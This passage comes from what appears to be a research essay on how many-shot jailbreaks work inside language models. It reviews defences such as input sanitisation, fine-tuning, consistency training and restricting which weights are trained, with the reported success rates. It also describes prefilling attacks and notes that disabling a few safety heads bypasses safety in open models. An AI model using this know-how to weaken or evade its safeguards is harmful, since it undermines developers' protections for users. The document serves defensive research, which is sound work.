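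The base model has few trained refusals to weaken, but it can still learn the "dax" and "wug" rule from harmful demonstrations and from their rewrites, so the researcher can measure that instead. If it uses the same heads for both, the two kinds of demonstration share their reading stage before safety training. The researcher can also check whether the heads that later carry refusal already respond differently to harmful content. They plausibly do, since Zhou and colleagues found that a safety-trained model stayed nearly as safe with its base model's attention weights.

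Successive checkpoints have the same architecture, so a researcher can also copy activations between them. The researcher could run a prompt of mixed demonstrations through the supervised version, save the outputs of selected heads, and insert them into the preference-trained version. If harmless demonstrations again raised harmful compliance, those heads would carry some of what preference optimisation had changed. Training may also have changed how later layers use the same vector, so the researcher should first confirm that copied activations preserve performance on the label task.

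The overall compliance rate changes from one stage to the next, so using the same number of demonstrations throughout could create floor effects at only some checkpoints. It would be better to choose the number separately for each checkpoint so that the intact jailbreak effects are about equal, and adjust the length of the rewrites to match. The result would also need to be tested in a second family of models. Feucht and colleagues found that some whole-word copying heads in OLMo 2 had started out as token-copying heads, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia. As Dai and Patel note, most developers don't release intermediate checkpoints, which limits the choice of a second family.

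## What would each answer mean for training defences?

Developers can train against many-shot jailbreaks without knowing how harmful demonstrations work. But the three candidate answers imply that such training would damage benign in-context learning to different degrees, so the results of a defence might also be evidence about the mechanism.

### What each answer predicts

In the invented learning curve from earlier, N demonstrations add 0.8 × N^0.7 to the log-odds of a behaviour, and compliance with a harmful request starts at −6. Suppose a harmless labelling rule starts at −2. Training could change these curves in three ways.

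| Effect of training | Harmful demonstrations needed for 50% compliance | Examples needed to follow the rule half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 4 |
| Compliance starts at −8 instead of −6 | 27 | 4 |
| Every demonstration has half its effect | 48 | 10 |
| Only harmful demonstrations have half their effect | 48 | 4 |

The outcome in the second row is possible under all three answers. Anil and colleagues saw roughly that outcome when training raised the intercept but did not change the slope.

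*Shared machinery* predicts that any attempt to flatten the slope will involve a trade-off. Weakening the shared parts gives the result in the third row, where both numbers grow by the same factor, about 2.7. This is bad for the developer because an attacker can easily supply 48 demonstrations, but a user who wants to show the model a format may not have ten examples.

Under *separate refusal suppression*, training could weaken only the parts through which harmful demonstrations reduce refusal, which gives the fourth row. If training removed that effect completely, no number of harmful demonstrations would be enough to make the model comply, and the model would still need four examples to learn the labelling rule. The developer would have to find those parts first.

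*Shared reading, separate refusal decision* also allows the fourth row, but only if training changes the right stage. Weakening the heads that read demonstrations would lead to the third row. Training should therefore leave those heads alone and strengthen the decision stage, so that the model refuses a harmful request whatever the assistant did in the examples. The model could then refuse too often if the decision stage ignored context, because earlier turns sometimes show that an alarming request is harmless, as when a question about killing the lights follows a conversation about lamps.

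### Training on many-shot prompts

Ackerman and Panickssery tested two defences on Llama-3.1-8B, separately and together. The first, input sanitisation, doesn't change the model. The company that hosts it strips the special markers for user and assistant turns from whatever a user submits, so an attacker can only imitate those turns with made-up labels. The second defence was to fine-tune all the model's layers on about 4,000 examples of three kinds:

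- **Many-shot jailbreaks that end well.** After at least eight demonstrations in which an assistant answers harmful questions or insults the user, the final response refuses or stays polite. Half of these prompts used the real turn markers and half used made-up labels.
- **Ordinary conversations** about science and everyday matters.
- **A few number-sequence puzzles**, which the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt.

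They tested the model with up to 48 demonstrations. Two of the four test sets came from the same sources as the training prompts, and the other two contained harmful questions from new sources. The table gives the share of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate at the largest number of demonstrations used for each set, which was 28 for the second new source and 48 for the rest.

| Test set | Neither defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
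|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, training source | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, first new source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, second new source | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Fine-tuning also flattened the many-shot curve. On three of the sets, additional demonstrations no longer made the harmful answer more likely. They still did on the harmful questions from the training source, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks would begin to work again at around 256 demonstrations. That would take about 32,000 tokens, four times what their prompts could hold, but many current models accept much longer prompts.

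They think including the made-up labels is why their training flattened the slope when Anil and colleagues' did not. They report that without examples using those labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set.

The test of harmless in-context learning was a parity task. Each example pairs a row of 16 ones and zeros with a row of 16 "evens" and "odds", and the prompt gives no instructions, so the model has to work out the rule. With 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. Its MT-Bench conversation score of 7.73 was not significantly different from the original's 7.85, and it refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous than the original did.

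The parity task is a narrow check. It resembles the number puzzles in the training set, so the fine-tuning may have protected this kind of task in particular. It is also very unlike a harmful demonstration, which is a conversation with a long answer, and it wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at picking up a tone or layout from example conversations. One small warning sign comes from long ordinary conversations, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the judges comparing the two models' replies, preferred the original model 53% of the time and the fine-tuned one 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style, since the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. They are probably right, because that model had trained on conversations written in a different style.

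### Does the result favour one answer?

The fine-tuned model's results are close to the fourth row of the first table. Harmful demonstrations lost most of their effect while the parity examples kept theirs, which seems to count against *shared machinery*.

But the training set taught the model both not to follow harmful patterns and to keep following numerical ones. A model that read both kinds of example with the same heads could learn to do this by adding a check on content, such as ignoring the pattern whenever the assistant in it behaves badly. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce a behavioural separation, which is consistent with all three answers. A more informative experiment would leave the number puzzles out of the training set and increase the strength of the training in steps. If performance on parity fell as the jailbreak weakened, the two kinds of in-context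 learning would probably share parts. If performance on parity held up, that would be some evidence that the separation existed before training.

Sanitisation is a simpler example of the same point. It stopped nearly all the jailbreaks on three of the four sets without changing any weights, so it can't have separated anything inside the model. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because the model couldn't parse the unfamiliar labels, in which case a more capable model would benefit less.

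Their failed experiments may be more informative about the mechanism. They tried steering the model with vectors that represent its recognition of its own text, or the difference between the user's words and the assistant's. At every layer and strength they tried, the vectors either did nothing against the jailbreak or disturbed both the jailbreak and normal in-context processing. *Shared machinery* predicts the second outcome. However, the vectors represented who was speaking, which may have little to do with how demonstrations act on refusal. Pushing a model hard enough along almost any direction also damages it in general. So this is weak evidence for shared parts, and I would give it little more weight than the fine-tuning result on the other side.

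### Training for consistent behaviour

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, a June 2026 study, takes a different approach. Its researchers trained models to treat a request inside a misleading wrapper as they treat the same request on its own. The loss is

loss = average distance between f(request alone) and f(wrapped request)

where f is some quantity inside the model or its output. The researchers compared four choices of f: the output probabilities, the residual stream, the activations inside the MLP layers, and the attention weights of each head. The model's own behaviour on the plain request supplies the target, so nobody has to write new answers.

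The results were modest against jailbreak wrappers. Before training, five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters answered an average of 35% of the harmful requests in one test set. The average was 27% after training that matched attention weights, 36% after training that matched outputs and 37% after training that matched MLP activations. The effect of matching attention weights varied widely between models. The rate fell from 51% to 23% in Gemma 3 4B but rose from 6% to 27% in Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly all the requests before training.

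These wrappers contained no harmful demonstrations. The study's closest test to that used prompts listing biographical facts about a person, which led a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to begin answering as that person. The researchers trained on facts about Hitler, then tested 24 harmful characters and 20 benign ones. The table gives the results with 32 facts in the prompt. The alignment score runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer answers.

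| What training matched | Harmful characters: adopted / alignment | Benign characters: adopted / alignment |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 93% / 11 | 97% / 90 |
| Outputs | 0% / 100 | 0% / 100 |
| Attention weights | 49% / 49 | 52% / 98 |
| MLP activations | 0% / 100 | 0% / 60 |
| Residual stream | 39% / 69 | 49% / 96 |

The researchers emphasise that matching outputs made the answers safe for every character. But the model also stopped adopting benign characters, and under every method its adoption of harmful and benign characters fell by similar amounts. Training on facts about Gandhi instead of Hitler gave the same result. This is a loss for a user who wants the model to play Ada Lovelace, as the trade-off under *shared machinery* would suggest. However, the training did nothing to preserve that ability, because its target was always an answer without any character. Adding examples that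 rewarded playing harmless characters might have made the two rates diverge, much as the number puzzles may have protected parity.

Whether a defence can work also depends on where the attack text appears. When an attacker prefills the opening of the model's answer, matching internal states over the request has no effect, because the prefilled words come after the request and leave those states unchanged. Only matching outputs worked against prefilling, reducing the added compliance from 52% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful demonstrations come before the request and do change its states, so all four methods could in principle apply to them.

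The head ablations described earlier, which reduced harmful compliance and mostly spared benign behaviour, come from an appendix to this study. The researchers ranked heads by how much the size of their output changed, refined the list with trial ablations, and tested it on held-out jailbreak prompts. The ablations are the study's best evidence that a narrow target exists for wrapped prompts. However, none of the study's training methods targeted those heads, and the researchers call the ablation a coarse edit. Weakening the heads instead of ablating them did little, so training that adjusts them gradually might also do little at first.

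### Training only part of the model

Component-restricted training uses a narrow target directly. A developer can update only chosen parts of the model, freeze those parts and train the rest, or restrict the direction in which the weights may move.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, tried the first two. They scored each weight by how much a typical change in it would affect the safety of the model's answers:

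score = |σ × (change in safety per unit change in the weight)|

σ is the standard deviation used to estimate how far the weight is likely to move. A weight that has a large effect per unit of change but is likely to move little can therefore score lower than one that has a smaller effect but is likely to move more. A separate judge model supplied the safety ratings.

Updating the highest-scoring 1% of weights on safe examples reduced the rate of harmful answers to jailbreak prompts from 62.5% to 19.1% in the base version of Llama 3 8B. Updating a random 1% reduced it only to 55.6%, so the choice of weights mattered. In the reverse experiment, training the safety-trained version on school mathematics while updating only the lowest-scoring 10% of weights raised accuracy from 71.1% to 78.0% and barely changed the rate of harmful answers, from 15.0% to 15.6%. Updating a random 10% gave almost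 the same accuracy but raised the rate of harmful answers to 26.1%.

A model can thus learn a new skill through weights that matter little for refusal. But in-context learning changes no weights, so the result doesn't show that the parts of the model that process examples are equally separate from refusal. In ordinary transformers, many of the highest-scoring weights were in the value matrices of middle layers, which determine what information attention heads move. Some of those heads may well process the examples.

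In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed only MLP neurons. They trained a probe to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, selected the neurons it relied on most, and grouped those that responded to similar prompts. They then trained one shared update for each group while keeping the rest of the model frozen. The training data paired direct harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. On 1,000 jailbreak prompts, the average success rate across ten models fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, close to the 1.0% from fine-tuning all the weights. After fine-tuning only the neurons chosen by an earlier method, SN-Tune, the average success rate was 50.4%.

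This approach suits *shared reading, separate refusal decision* well because it froze every attention weight, including those of the heads that read demonstrations. Later heads can still behave differently because they receive altered inputs from the MLP layers. The main test used role-play, obfuscation and indirect requests instead of harmful demonstrations. It would be useful to plot the many-shot curve for such a model, along with its curve on a harmless task.

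*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes the third form of restriction, *SafeLoRA*. This method subtracts a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and uses the difference to define a safety subspace. If a later update points too far from that subspace, SafeLoRA projects the update onto it. For instance, if the subspace were the first axis, an update of (1, 3) would become (1, 0). But the difference between the two models also contains what the model learned about following instructions, so the subspace isn't specific to refusal.

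Successful training in one part of the network doesn't show that refusal was originally located there, because training can build a defence in a part that wasn't responsible for the weakness. The consistency study's jailbreak defences changed only attention weights, while Behrouzi and colleagues changed only MLP weights, and both reduced harmful answers in some models. In the consistency study, matching attention weights worked best, although wrappers drew about as much attention when the model refused as when it complied.

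Conversely, a developer could protect a real safety mechanism and still lose the behaviour it supports. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) summarises earlier work in which freezing the neurons most important for safety did not generally stop later fine-tuning from undoing the model's safety. Other weights can change enough to bypass the frozen ones.

Component-restricted training could still help to distinguish the answers if combined with the ablations described earlier. A researcher would identify the heads that the original model needs for a harmless task, then train against many-shot jailbreaks twice, once with those heads frozen and once with only those heads trainable. The training set would contain no harmless tasks from the prompt. If training with the heads frozen flattened the harmful curve without impairing the harmless task, the developer would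 have found the narrow target that two of the answers predict, or created one. The researcher would need to ablate the same heads before training to tell which.

A defence confined to a few components would take little compute to train and be easy to check for side effects, but in an open model, anyone with the weights would have less to remove to disable it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* treats safety that depends on a small number of heads as a vulnerability, because disabling those heads is enough to bypass it.
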